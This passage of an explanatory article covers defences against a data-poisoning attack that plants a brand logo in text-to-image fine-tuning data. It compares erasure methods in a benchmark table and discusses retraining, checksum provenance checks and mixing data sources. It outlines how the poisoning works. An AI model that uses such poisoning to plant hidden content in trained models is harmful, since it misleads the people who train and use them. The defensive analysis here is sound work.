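| FLUX.1-dev | Prompt negation | 74.7% | 73.2% | 83.1% |

The methods that removed nearly all traces of the brand also destroyed the picture. Prompt negation, which only tells the model to avoid the brand, kept most of the picture but almost always left the brand in place.

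The overall score is the average of the similarity and the share of pictures without the brand. UCE on SDXL scored highest, at 67%. But if an unchanged picture gets full marks for similarity, doing nothing would score 73% on the same model, more than any method in the benchmark. Equal weights may not suit someone who badly wants a logo gone, but the result shows how much these methods change the picture.

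A planted logo presents another problem because the erasure methods need a specified target. Malarz and colleagues identified each brand by its name. One method, for example, teaches the model to treat "Audi" as just "car". In the KAIST attack, no caption mentions the logo, so the model doesn't learn to associate it with a name. Erasing "Avengers" would therefore probably not remove the emblem from the backpack.

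A trainer who still has the data is better off deleting the adapter, removing the poisoned images and training again. Someone who has only the finished model could try training it further on clean images, which should gradually stop it from adding the logo. Jang and colleagues didn't test how much clean data this would take.

### Checking sources and mixing them

In the KAIST scenario, the user takes a whole dataset from one stranger. If the dataset is an altered copy of a known collection, knowing where the images came from would help, because the user could download the original instead. A checksum (a short code calculated from a file) can show whether a file has changed since it was published. Checksums would also detect an image replaced at an old web address, but they would raise many false alarms because web images often change for ordinary reasons.

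Provenance checks don't help when the attacker is the original publisher. An attacker who makes a new collection with the logo already in it can supply valid checksums and a truthful record of who uploaded it. The user then has to decide whether to trust the publisher.

Training on several sources limits the damage from any one of them. If a user combines $k$ datasets of equal size and one is fully poisoned, the poisoning ratio is $1/k$. With four sources it is 25%, and at that ratio the logo still appeared in about one Midjourney picture in ten. With twenty it is 5%, which may be too low to have a noticeable effect. The protection is weaker if one source is much larger than the others, if several accounts belong to the same attacker, or if the datasets contain images copied from one another. It is also weaker against a logo tied to a subject such as backpacks, since one source might supply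 nearly all the images of that subject.

A planted logo is also easier to identify when the training data comes from several sources, because it would appear in only one of them, while a common brand should turn up in most. If a suspicious emblem shows up in the finished model's pictures, the trainer can retrain with one source left out at a time, which is practical with small adapters. The emblem should disappear when the poisoned source is left out.

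Mixing sources is harder for someone who wants a particular style. The tarot images come from a 1920 deck in the public domain, so a user might find another scan and compare the cards. But there may be only one collection of a living artist's work to train on.
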